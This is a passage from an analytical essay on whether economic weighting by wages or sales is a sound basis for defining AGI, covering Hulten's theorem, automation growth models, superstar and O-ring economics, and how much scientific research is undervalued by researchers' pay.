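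If a definition is meant to describe what AI can do, a legal ban alone shouldn't lower the score, but the need for checks that catch real mistakes should. Hospitals could find out whether a doctor's sign-off is only a legal requirement or also catches mistakes by recording how often the doctor changes the system's diagnosis and whether the change was right. If the changes made diagnoses no more accurate, the system would belong in the first row. Being sure about rare, disastrous errors would require a great many cases, and doctors who have learned to trust the system might stop looking for them.

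## Is a domain's share of the economy the right measure of what AI gains in it are worth?

Economic weighting treats an advance in a large domain as worth more than the same advance in a small one. A theorem in economics supports this when the advances are small. But AGI would bring large advances, and a domain's share of the economy can be a poor guide to what those are worth.

### Hulten's theorem

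In 1978, the economist Charles Hulten worked out how much a whole economy gains when one producer in it becomes more productive. The gain equals the producer's own improvement times its sales as a share of GDP. With many producers, one adds up the results:

*growth in total productivity = (λ₁ × a₁) + (λ₂ × a₂) + … + (λₙ × aₙ)*

Each λ is one producer's sales divided by GDP, and each *a* is the percentage by which that producer's output rises with the same inputs. Total productivity, or total factor productivity (TFP), is the economy's output relative to all the labour and capital it uses. If labour and capital stay the same, GDP grows by the same percentage as TFP. Suppose hairdressers' sales are 1% of GDP and a better technique lets them do 5% more haircuts with the same staff and supplies. GDP then rises by 0.05%.

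The theorem works because, in a competitive economy, the price of a haircut shows what one more haircut is worth to customers. The new technique might also lead some hairdressers to change jobs. But if the economy is efficient, workers and materials are already where they add the most value, so moving a few of them makes almost no difference. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) point out in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* that one can therefore predict the effect from sales figures alone, without knowing who supplies whom or how easily firms can replace one input with another.

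When AI improves only the labour that goes into a product, as it often does, the right weight is what the producer pays for that labour as a share of GDP. Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP in the United States, so an occupation with 3% of the wage bill has a weight of 2%, and a 1% gain in its workers' productivity raises GDP by 0.02%. Wage shares rank small gains in the right order because the same two-thirds applies to every occupation. This is the strongest formal argument for weighting AI's abilities by pay.

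### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, used a version of the theorem to estimate how much AI will add to productivity within ten years:

*productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks*

He began with exposure ratings, which suggested that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their share of the economy. He assumed that using AI would be profitable for 23% of these, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. Experiments with AI at work suggested labour savings of nearly 30%, and labour makes up about half of costs, so the total cost saving on these tasks is a little over 14%. Multiplying 4.6% by that saving gives about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

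Acemoglu considers even this too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Much other work depends on context and has no such measure, so he lowered the figure to less than 0.53%. His estimate had hardly changed by June 2026, when he expected a productivity gain of about 0.55% over ten years and a 1% to 1.5% rise in GDP, with AI profitably automating only about 5% of tasks, according to Lichtenberg (2026).

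Others have used the same formula and reached much higher figures. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, replaced Acemoglu's inputs with their own reading of the evidence and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. That is roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure. When Aghion and Bunel instead assumed that AI would resemble past technological revolutions, they got 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. *AI Economics* (2026) describes an Anthropic calculation that applies Acemoglu's framework to records of how people use Claude and gives 0.7 to 1.8 points. But people use Claude where they expect it to help, so the savings may be smaller on tasks they don't use it for.

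None of these replies disputes the theorem. If AI cut the cost of tasks that make up a quarter of the economy by 28%, the gain over ten years would be 7%. Whether that is plausible depends on how quickly AI improves and how many firms adopt it. Acemoglu seems to assume too little improvement, because he applies exposure ratings based on 2023 models to a whole decade.

Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out the output AI could add by improving machines that already do their tasks without people, creating new products, or speeding up science. He doubts that better machines or faster science will matter much within ten years, and he thinks some new products will do harm, such as algorithms for manipulating people online. These are reasons to expect smaller benefits, but hardly to assume there will be none.

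A smaller problem is that Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, treats a 40% cut in the time a writing task takes as a 40% gain in productivity. This approximation works only for small gains. If AI cuts the time by 40%, a worker can write 67% more in a day, since 1 divided by 0.6 is 1.67.

### Why large gains are different

Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with the electricity industry to show that Hulten's theorem is reliable only for small changes. Each has sales of about 4% of US GDP, so by the theorem, a 1% fall in productivity in either one should reduce GDP by the same amount. But if Walmart closed, its customers could go to other shops, while a country without electricity would lose most of its other industries too.

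A price reflects marginal value, the value of one more unit, such as another hour of electric light in a house that already has plenty. It is a poor guide to the total value of having electricity. Sales shares are built from prices, so they have the same limitation. For the oil crises of the 1970s, Hulten's theorem gives a loss of 0.23% of world output. Baqaee and Farhi raise the figure to 0.61% by allowing for oil's growing share of spending as it became scarce.

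When products depend on each other, sales shares overstate the benefit of large gains and understate the harm from large losses. A household with free electricity would use more of it, but it would still need food, furniture and someone to fix the roof. The first extra units of electricity would be worth nearly their old price, and later ones much less.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task's output makes up for less of another's. At σ = 1, each task's share of spending stays the same however cheap the task becomes, so Hulten's weights never change. When σ is below 1, tasks depend on each other more strongly, and those that AI can't do become weak links that limit total output.

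Adding up tasks separately can also go wrong within a single job. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, treat production as a sequence of steps and call an unbroken run of AI steps a chain. Suppose a report has three steps of an hour each, and a person needs 20 minutes to set up and check each chain. An AI system that can do only the first and third steps leaves the person with 100 minutes of work, a saving of 80 minutes. If it can also do the middle step, the person needs only 20 minutes, which saves another 80. The middle step is a third of the original work, but automating it saves as much time as automating the other two combined. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect steady improvements in AI to produce uneven gains in productivity.

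### What is unlimited output of one task worth?

Jones and Tonetti have a formula for the most extreme case, in which AI can produce unlimited amounts of whatever a task produces. If the task's original share of the economy is *s*, and σ is below one, then:

*new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))*

The formula comes from a standard model that combines the outputs of different tasks. The model raises each output to the power (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below one, so a task's term shrinks to zero as its output grows without limit, just as 1/x does as x grows. Before the change, the task accounts for a fraction *s* of the total and everything else for 1 − *s*. Afterwards only the 1 − *s* remains, and converting it back into output gives the formula.

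At σ = 1/2, the exponent is −1 and the formula becomes 1/(1 − *s*). Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a rise of about 2%. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses this example to show how little an infinite supply of one thing can achieve. The results for larger shares depend heavily on σ:

| Share of the economy with unlimited output | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
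|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula gives the same result at σ = 0.2, but at σ = 0.75 the same advance would multiply GDP by eight.

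The last tasks matter most in every column. At σ = 1/2, unlimited output of the first 10% of the economy raises total output by 11%. Going from 80% to 90% raises total output from five to ten times its original level, a gain about 45 times as large. As the remaining share approaches zero, total output grows without limit. An economically weighted score doesn't reflect this difference, because it rises by ten points in both cases. Nothing special happens at 50% either, where the Charter's "most" begins.

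The formula assumes that everyone else's work stays the same, so the people who used to do the automated tasks produce nothing afterwards. If they and their equipment could move to the remaining tasks and be as productive there as those already doing them, the gains would be much larger. With half the economy automated and σ = 1/2, the remaining half would have twice the inputs, and output would quadruple instead of doubling. Workers need time to learn new jobs, so the formula is a better guide to the first few years than to the long run.

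### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti also built a model in which automation spreads over time. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people, and the extra output funds research that improves the machines further. This feedback should accelerate growth, but weak links limit the acceleration.

The model depends on several assumptions:

- The set of tasks is fixed. A new technology can change how people till soil, for instance, but it doesn't create a new kind of task.
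- The elasticity between tasks is 0.3. Estimates for machines and workers as a whole mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits, because they include the effect of moving tasks from people to machines.
- On average, the tasks that firms automate next are ones with high labour costs.
- In each sector, the share of tasks already automated is whatever ChatGPT estimated when they asked it to list essential tasks and judge each one by decade.

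They call the last of these a "heroic measurement", and it is the weakest part of the work. ChatGPT's estimates imply that machines did about a third of the private sector's tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and that machines' productivity has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If tasks moved to machines only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The historical evidence that machines have improved rapidly therefore depends on ChatGPT's judgements, which nobody has checked independently.

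The simulations cover one scenario in which AI continues the automation trends of the whole private sector and another in which the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has.

| | Past trends continue | Everything automates like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly productivity growth | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
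| Economic growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |

These figures are from a preliminary version dated March 2026. In a newer run, which Jones presented in May, growth in the faster scenario reaches 13% by 2040.

Jones and Tonetti ran each scenario with and without a small set of tasks that machines can never take over. In the faster scenario, if machines eventually take over every task, income becomes infinite before 2060, which is best read as the point where the model stops being useful. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. In the slower scenario, these futures look nearly the same for the next 75 years. A very small part of today's economy can therefore determine the long-run outcome with little visible effect for decades.

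### Will the weak links last?

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's faster scenario. He thinks general-purpose robots will match a typical worker by about 2030, after which most weak links will be something other than human labour. The value of σ for human tasks would then hardly matter. He also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of what recent AI can do.

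His argument correctly identifies the disagreement, but he offers little evidence for his date. He relies mainly on AI's rapid progress on software and other cognitive tasks, which he expects to carry over to physical work, where humanoid robots are still unproven. He also accepts that energy and other limits will remain. Conversable Economist adds land, natural resources and the time organisations and governments take to adapt.

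*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) questions the structure of Jones and Tonetti's model instead. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks at once, but companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever was holding back production. The essay also suggests counting AI systems as a separate workforce, which could grow much faster than the human population, and letting AI research speed itself up. It notes that AI might also help people with the tasks it can't take over. In the model, people and machines never work on the same task together, so a good AI assistant doesn't make a nurse any faster at nursing.

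These extensions are sensible, but the essay doesn't build them into a model to estimate how much they matter. There is also some historical reason for caution about aiming research at weak links. Between 1948 and 2014, sectors with slow productivity growth took up a growing share of the US economy, which increased the reward for improving them, but many stayed slow. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that this shift reduced total productivity growth by 20 percentage points over the period.

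Easier substitution would also produce faster growth. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which AI has unlimited output in cognitive work that now earns a third of GDP. Total output rises by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3, but more than triples at σ = 0.75. The estimates behind their choice of σ come from past machines, most of which could do only a few things. AI systems that can switch between tasks might substitute more easily for one another and for people. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) describe a model from the research institute Epoch AI in which AI causes growth surges more easily than they expected.

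Jones and Tonetti's evidence from computing is harder for their critics to dismiss. Computing power has become far more abundant since the 1970s, but the share of income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace everything else, firms should have spent a growing share of their budgets on it as it became cheaper. The falling share is what one would expect if σ is below one, though it doesn't show that AI agents will follow the same pattern.

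### Weights that change as AI improves

The falling share of income going to computers illustrates a wider problem for economic weighting. When a task becomes cheap, its share of the economy can shrink even though people do more of it than ever. Farming's share of American jobs is far smaller than it was in 1900, though food is just as necessary. Under today's weights, a machine would get almost no credit for being able to do every farm job.

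AI could therefore lose credit because of its own success. Suppose a town earns 60% of its income from paperwork and 40% from care, with σ = 1/2. An AI system outperforms people at all the paperwork but none of the care. It then improves so much that the town produces ten times as much paperwork and the same amount of care.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 217 |
| Paperwork's share of income | 60% | 13% |
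| Care's share of income | 40% | 87% |

With weights from before the change, the system still scores 60% and does "most" of the town's work. With current weights, its score falls to 13%, although it can still do everything it could before and does it better. If paperwork became unlimited, the score would fall to zero.

Pay can also change within a single job. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but Jones points out that there are now more of them and they earn more. He attributes this to the fact that radiologists do more than read scans. If AI makes reading scans cheap, the rest of the job may become more valuable. A system that could only read scans would then score lower under a measure that weights whole occupations by current pay, because a job it can't fully do would count for more.

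Under Hulten's theorem, current weights are still the right measure of what the next small improvement would be worth. After the change in the town, a 1% improvement in care adds 0.87% to output, while the same improvement in paperwork adds 0.13%. A government deciding which research to fund should use these newer figures, or a forecast of how they will change.

Fixed weights are better for a definition of AGI, which is meant to measure how much of human work a system can do. With them, a system's score changes only when its abilities change or someone measures them better. The weights should come from a year before AI had much effect on pay and prices. The obvious choice is 2018, when OpenAI published the Charter, since nobody could have picked it to help or hurt a particular system. But fixed weights don't solve the problem of marginal and total value, because electricity would still count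 for about 4% no matter how badly people needed it.

Fixed weights also leave out work that didn't exist in the base year. Suppose a system outperforms people at 60% of the work done in 2018, but half of all pay now goes to new kinds of work that it can't do. Even if the older work kept its relative weights, the system would cover only 30% of current work. People learned those new jobs, so a system that couldn't learn them would lack an important part of general ability. A definition could keep the 2018 weights and separately test whether the system can learn a sample of newer jobs to a professional standard.

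## Does economic weighting reward breadth or peak performance?

The score can favour breadth or peak performance, depending on how *p*, each domain's performance figure, is defined. Breadth is the share of domains in which a system reaches a set human standard, and peak performance is how far the system exceeds that standard in its best domains.

Under a threshold rule, *p* is 1 if the system outperforms people in a domain and 0 if it doesn't. Going from slightly better than people to vastly better doesn't change *p*, so a system can raise its score only by outperforming people in more domains. OpenAI's Charter uses a threshold, since its definition requires systems to outperform humans but doesn't specify by how much.

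Under a market-value rule, *p* is the value of the system's output divided by the value of the human output it replaces. Because *p* has no upper limit, a very high *p* in one domain can make up for zeros in others.

Suppose a generalist AI system is slightly better than the median worker in occupations that account for 60% of an economy's wages, and a specialist system is far better than the best workers in occupations that account for 5%. Both are useless at everything else. The threshold rule, with the median worker as the standard, gives the generalist 60% and the specialist 5%.

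Suppose that each system takes over all the work in its occupations. The generalist's output is worth about what people in those occupations earned, $60 billion. The specialist's output would match that if customers valued it at 12 times the $5 billion they paid for human work. At 15 times, it would be worth $75 billion, and the specialist would lead.

Few kinds of work could reach that multiple. A flawless tax return is worth more than an ordinary one, but hardly 12 times as much. Weak links also limit how much any one domain can add. If a domain makes up a twentieth of the economy, even unlimited output there would raise total output by only about 5% at σ = 1/2. Peaks are more likely to dominate where ordinary work is worth almost nothing, as in drug development, where a drug that cures no one has little value.

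The market-value rule can also favour broad but mediocre systems, because it gives credit for work below the human standard. A system whose output in every domain is worth 70% of a person's would score 70% under that rule and zero under the threshold rule.

A compromise is to allow partial credit but cap *p* at 1. Hendrycks and colleagues' cognitive score works this way. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so proving open conjectures would not raise its total.

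A threshold rule doesn't necessarily require breadth in a single system. The Charter refers to "systems", so eleven specialist systems that each cover a different 5% of the wage bill could together cover more than half of it.

### Which human sets the standard?

The generalist's 60% depends entirely on the choice of comparison. This table applies stricter standards to the same two systems:

| What the system must outperform | Generalist | Specialist |
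|---|---|---|
| The median worker in each occupation | 60% | 5% |
| An expert in the top tenth of the occupation | 0% | 5% |
| The best person in the world | 0% | 5% |

A small change in the standard can therefore reduce a broad system's score to zero without changing the specialist's. The specialist scores higher under the two stricter standards, but it falls far short of "most" work under all of them.

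Counting the pay of the workers a system outperforms could avoid the sudden drop. The generalist outperforms the less skilled half of workers in its occupations. If that half earns 40% of the pay there, the generalist scores 24%.

Comparing AI with the median adult rather than the median worker would make the Charter's definition far too easy to meet for skilled work. Most adults can't interpret Turkish or fit a dental crown, so a system could be a terrible dentist and still outperform them.

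At the other extreme, nobody is the best in the world at more than one or two things, so a system that met this standard in most occupations would have a range of abilities that no person has come close to. That may be a good description of superintelligence, but it is a strange requirement for being as general as a person.

GDPval falls between these extremes. It compares AI systems with experienced professionals, who are probably better than the median worker in their occupations. A system that wins half its comparisons with randomly chosen members of such a group is roughly level with the group's median member, but it could still lose nearly every comparison with the best one.

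An experienced but ordinary professional seems the most sensible comparison for a definition based on paid work. Employers pay for that standard in most jobs, and researchers can recruit enough such people to test AI against. But the comparison is not very informative about markets where customers want only the best.

### Why pay can rise faster than talent

The economist Sherwin Rosen described such markets in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). His model has two conditions. The first is that many poor performances don't replace an excellent one, so few people would trade an evening with a great soprano for ten evenings with bad ones. The second is that the best performer can serve a very large market, because the cost per copy of a recording barely rises when it sells to a million people instead of a thousand.

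A small advantage in talent earns more in a larger market. Suppose listeners value the best soprano's recording at $2 more than the second-best soprano's. The best soprano can charge nearly $2 more and still win every customer. With a million customers, her advantage is worth nearly $2 million. If she could sing only to 1,000 people in a theatre, it would be worth nearly $2,000.

Economists disagree about how well this describes real stars. Adler (2005) writes in *Stardom and Talent* that there is no agreement even on how success in the arts relates to talent. People may choose a singer partly because their friends already know her songs, so an early lead could make her a star even if she is no more talented than others. Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, argues that markets without Rosen's special conditions can also produce stars, and that small differences in quality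 may not lead to large differences in earnings.

Gabaix and Landier applied similar reasoning to chief executives in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008). In their model, a talented chief executive raises a company's value by a certain percentage, so the same talent is worth more to a larger company. The largest companies therefore outbid the others for the best executives. Gabaix and Landier estimate that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a company's value by 0.016%, yet the best earns over 500% more.

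A manager who raises a firm's value by 0.016% adds $80 million at a company worth $500 billion, but only $80 at a shop worth $500,000. A score based on market value would be very different in the two cases, even though the manager's skill is identical, because it measures the stakes of a decision as well as the ability of whoever makes it.

Gabaix and Landier calculate the 0.016% from a model that assumes companies pay chief executives what their talent is worth, rather than measuring talent directly. Others attribute high executive pay to weak boards, or to incentive schemes that must pay more on average because the payout is uncertain. Gabaix and Landier consider it implausible that weak boards explain most of the rise in pay since the early 1980s, since about 80% of the average American chief executive's pay would then be unearned.

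Later data fit the link between pay and company size. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix and colleagues report that executive pay fell 28% between 2007 and 2009, while company values fell 17%. Over the next two years, pay rose 22% and company values rose 19%. This pattern doesn't prove that talent is the reason, because weak boards might also pay more when share prices are high.

### What happens when excellence can be copied?

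A chief executive can run only one large company at a time, so companies bid against each other for the best. An AI system can work for all of them at once. Like Rosen's recording, it can be copied for many customers, but each copy can also do new work instead of repeating an old performance. However, copying can also eliminate the high price of top performance, especially if several developers reach a similar level.

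Suppose an AI system writes a market report that is worth $100 to a customer and costs $1 to produce. The customer's only alternative is a consultant who charges $50 for a report worth $60, which leaves the customer $10 better off. The AI's developer can charge almost $90, since the customer would still gain slightly more than from hiring the consultant.

Then a rival releases a system whose reports are worth $98 and also cost $1. If competition pushes the rival's price down to $1, the better system can charge only about $3 for a report worth $100, the rival's price plus the $2 difference in value. If the rival catches up completely, the price falls to $1.

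The first system is as good as ever, and its report is still far better than the consultant's. But its price now depends on its lead over the next-best AI system rather than over people. As with the $100 billion profit test, a score based on price would fall whenever a competitor caught up.

The same thing can happen to the two systems in the invented economy. This table assumes that running each one costs 2% of the wages it replaces:

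| | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the work to customers | $60bn | $75bn |
| Revenue when rivals sell equally good copies at cost | $1.2bn | $0.1bn |
| Value left with customers | $58.8bn | $74.9bn |

The specialist provides more value to customers, but the generalist earns 12 times as much revenue under full competition, because revenue then reflects the amount of work and not its quality. A market-value rule therefore needs to specify whose value it counts and when.

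Real prices may not fall this far. Developers have to recover the cost of training their systems, which only a few companies may be able to afford. Customers may also stay with a system they trust or have built into their own software. Even a small lead can be lucrative in a very large market, since a $2 advantage per report would be worth $2 billion across a billion reports.

Some exceptional skills also lose their value to users when everyone has them. A brilliant AI lawyer helps one side win a lawsuit, but if both sides use the same system, neither gains an advantage. Top performers in law, advertising and share trading earn part of their pay by beating other people, so prices from those fields would overstate what society gains from making an equally skilled AI widely available.

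### Do clients still pay for the best freelancers?

If AI makes good work easier to produce, clients may care less about who does it. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) looked for this effect on Upwork, tracking 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026.

Siddiq and Zhang used a statistical model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win each quarter. The model's inputs were the freelancers' descriptions of themselves, their education and work history, their reputation on the site, and their hourly rates. Siddiq and Zhang then measured how much each type of information contributed to the predictions. They compared job categories with different levels of direct AI exposure before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

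The table shows changes in the most exposed categories relative to unexposed ones. The end-of-period figures come from UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI*.

| | Average after ChatGPT | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of descriptions, credentials and reputation | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Importance of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Hiring advantage of freelancers with strong profiles | −6.2% | −10.3% |

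Cheaper freelancers also gained work, winning 7.9% more contracts in the most exposed categories by the end of the period, according to UCLA Anderson Review. This helps rule out the explanation that price came to matter more because clients took a high rate as a sign of quality.

These results suggest that AI has made freelancers more interchangeable. But the change is modest, since a strong profile kept about nine-tenths of its earlier advantage. It may also partly reflect changes in the jobs on offer. If clients now use chatbots for simple writing and post different jobs, they will hire different freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that they can't fully separate this effect from a change in how clients judge freelancers.

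The study has other limitations. Most of the profile information, including hourly rates, comes from a single snapshot in March 2026, which leaves out freelancers who had closed their accounts by then. Counting contracts also gives a $50 job the same weight as a $5,000 one. Most importantly, the study covers only the hiring of people, so it supports the idea that AI can erode the premium for human skill but doesn't show how much a provider can charge for an excellent AI system's output.

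If the premium keeps shrinking, total wages in the affected occupations may shrink too, which would reduce the credit AI gets for working in them.

### Unlimited geniuses

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, consider a more extreme case in which AI supplies unlimited expert problem-solving. In their model, each question lies at some distance from what people already know. Routine workers extend existing knowledge, which stops being useful beyond a certain distance. Geniuses can work out an answer to any question, but harder ones take more effort. AI geniuses can also do this, but they are less efficient than human geniuses on questions far from existing knowledge.

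The formulas for the value of an answer at distance *d* are:

*routine worker: 1 − d/q, or zero if d is greater than q*

*genius: 1 − η × d²*

Here *q* is the distance at which routine workers stop being useful, and η (eta) measures how quickly the genius's costs rise. The following example uses *q* = 0.4, with η = 1 for human geniuses and η = 2 for AI.

| Distance from known answers | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius |
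|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Before AI, a manager with only a few human geniuses should assign them to questions at 0.4, where they add 0.84 compared with a routine worker. Once AI is available, they add only 0.16 there, so they should move to questions at 0.5, where they add 0.25. AI takes over the easier questions, including all the routine workers' questions once the organisation has adjusted.

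The model doesn't include prices or wages, but if AI answers were almost free, customers would probably pay a human genius at most 0.25, the amount by which her answer beats the AI's. Before AI, her work could have been worth up to 0.84. She might therefore earn less for answering harder questions, although customers would get more and better answers overall.

In this model, a system with a high enough peak is also broad. Agrawal and colleagues assume that *q* is below 0.5 and that every question is within 0.5 of existing knowledge. Their formulas then imply that an AI system good enough to add any value on the most distant questions also beats routine workers on every question those workers can answer. This result holds because questions in the model differ only in their distance from what is known. Real work varies in many other ways, so the model is more convincing within one field than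 across the economy. For example, a system that can prove difficult theorems may still be unable to calm an angry customer.

### When every step has to work

Superstar models reward exceptional work, but much paid work loses its value if one step goes wrong. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his model after the part that failed in the space shuttle *Challenger*. Each task has a quality, *q*, between zero and one, which is the share of the product's value that survives the task on average. (This *q* has nothing to do with the *q* in *Genius on Demand*.) The qualities multiply:

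*expected value = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ*

For a job with ten steps, small differences in quality have large effects:

| Quality of the ten steps | Share of full value |
|---|---|
| All at 95% | 60% |
| Nine at 95%, one perfect | 63% |
| All at 99% | 90% |
| Nine at 99%, one at 50% | 46% |

Suppose a job has ten independent steps that must all succeed, and a system completes each one 95% of the time. Perfecting one step raises the system's success rate on the whole job by about three percentage points, while raising every step to 99% adds about thirty. This model therefore favours breadth within a job. A system that does nine steps almost perfectly but is poor at the tenth delivers less value than one that is fairly good at all ten.

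In Kremer's model, as in Rosen's, which it builds on, pay rises faster than skill. Workers who are 99% reliable at each step are only about 4% better at it than workers who are 95% reliable, but together they produce 51% more. They do so by making fewer mistakes rather than by doing exceptional work. Careful workers are also worth most alongside other careful workers, so Kremer expects firms to group people of similar skill.

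The O-ring model assumes that quantity can't make up for poor quality, so two mediocre chefs don't equal one good one. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, Garett Jones (not the Jones who wrote about automation with Tonetti) adds a second type of job, in which two mediocre workers do as much useful work as one excellent worker. Moving boxes might be an example. Cheap copies of a mediocre AI system could take over these jobs without matching the best people, but more copies alone would not help in O-ring jobs.

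Kremer also assumes that mistakes in different steps are independent. If the same AI system does every step, its mistakes may cluster in the same difficult cases. In the extreme case where all ten steps fail together or succeed together, the job succeeds 95% of the time instead of 60%. But a mistaken figure in the first step can also spoil later steps. The 60% is therefore only an illustration and does not predict how often a real AI agent would succeed.

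### When a worse machine improves the result

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add a worker with limited time to the model. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can give more attention to the others and do them better. They call this the focus mechanism.

Suppose a lawyer has ten hours to research and argue a case. The quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and the value of the case is the product of the two qualities. If she splits her time equally, the value is 5 × 5 = 25. An AI system then takes over the research but achieves a quality of only 4. The lawyer spends all ten hours on the argument, and the value rises to 4 × 10 = 40.

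The AI is worse at research than the lawyer was, so a threshold rule would give it no credit for the task, even though it raises the value of the case by 60%. In this example, the AI helps as long as its quality is above 2.5. A market-value rule would count this benefit if it measured the whole case and not just the research.

Suppose the same AI could also argue the case at a quality of 4. Handing over both tasks would reduce the value to 16. If the AI's quality at both tasks rose gradually, the lawyer would keep arguing cases until that quality passed 10, and then the AI would suddenly take over everything. Gans and Goldfarb similarly find that steady improvements in machines can lead to abrupt changes in how firms use them, and that workers' income can rise while automation is only partial, because better machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. They conclude that when tasks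 depend on each other, exposure indices overstate how many workers AI will displace, because they add up tasks separately.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. Gans accepts that this could happen if lower prices and better service attract enough new customers. Otherwise, firms may need fewer lawyers.

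Demirer and colleagues identify another reason firms may use AI for steps that people would do better. Passing work between people and AI takes time, so a firm may leave a step to AI if AI already does the steps before and after it. In their data, AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. The steps firms give to AI are therefore a poor guide to where it outperforms people.

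### Is it better to be reliable or brilliant?

Average scores can hide the difference between reliability (how rarely a system fails) and brilliance (how good its best work is). A system that always delivers work worth 70% of the maximum has a quality of 0.7 in Kremer's model, and so does one that delivers perfect work 70% of the time and worthless work otherwise.

Which system is more useful depends on whether someone can recognise bad work before relying on it. If they can, and attempts are cheap, the erratic system is better. Five independent attempts have a 99.8% chance of producing at least one perfect result, while the steady system never gets above 70%. For example, software can check a formal mathematical proof, so thousands of failed attempts may waste only computing time. The same logic applies to rare discoveries, where the value of one success can cover the cost of many failures.

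If nobody can spot the failures, the erratic system could be dangerous. A hospital would rather have a slightly cautious dosing system than one that is usually perfect but occasionally lethal. At GPT-5's rate of about one catastrophic failure in 55 GDPval tasks, a worker who accepted ten results without checking them would have about a 17% chance of accepting at least one catastrophic failure. GPT-5 is now an old model, but the same calculation works with any system's failure rate, and a system with a high win rate can still fail catastrophically.

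Wages can't show whether a definition of AGI should measure an AI's worst performance or its best. Airline pilots are paid well partly because they almost never make a serious mistake, while songwriters can earn a fortune from one hit even if all their other songs fail. If the two occupations had the same total wages, they would get the same economic weight, but a sensible test would judge an AI pilot by its worst flights and an AI songwriter by its best songs.

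## What weight should scientific research get?

Scientists earn about 1.3% of all wages in the United States, slightly less than lawyers do. If work is weighted by wages, an AI system that outperformed every scientist would be only slightly closer to doing "most economically valuable work", even if its discoveries ended several diseases. Economists generally think that research is worth much more than researchers earn, and some have estimated how much more.

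### How much do researchers earn?

The 1.3% comes from May 2025 data in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). About 1.47 million people worked in life, physical and social science occupations and earned an average of $94,600 a year, or $139 billion in total. All 155 million employees in the data earned an average of $69,770, or $10.85 trillion in total.

That group is a poor match for the people who do research. It includes school psychologists, forestry technicians and workplace safety specialists, but leaves out professors, computer scientists and engineers. Drawing the boundary elsewhere changes the share a great deal:

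| Who counts as a researcher | Wage bill | Wage share |
|---|---|---|
| Life and physical scientists only | $70bn | 0.6% |
| The whole science group | $139bn | 1.3% |
| The group plus science managers, computer research scientists, and university teachers of science and engineering | $202bn | 1.9% |
| All of these plus every engineer | $418bn | 3.8% |

The third row is probably the most sensible, though professors spend much of their time teaching. The fourth row is too broad because many engineers maintain existing products. The calculations below use 2% as a round figure and 1.3% as a lower alternative.

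Spending on research and development (R&D) is larger than researchers' pay because it also covers laboratories, materials and computing. Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, so 2% of wages is roughly 1.3% of GDP. R&D spending was about 2.7% of GDP in the figures economists have used to estimate the value of R&D, and has since risen to roughly 3.5%.

### Why does pay understate the value of research?

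The customer who pays for a carpenter's table is the one who gets to use it. If a chemist finds a cheaper way to make fertiliser, her employer can charge for it while a patent lasts, but rivals will eventually copy the method, farmers abroad will buy cheaper fertiliser, and other chemists will build on her results. Any number of people can use an idea at once. Her employer can't charge most of them, so it has no reason to pay her for what they gain. A mathematician can't charge anyone for using a theorem she proves.

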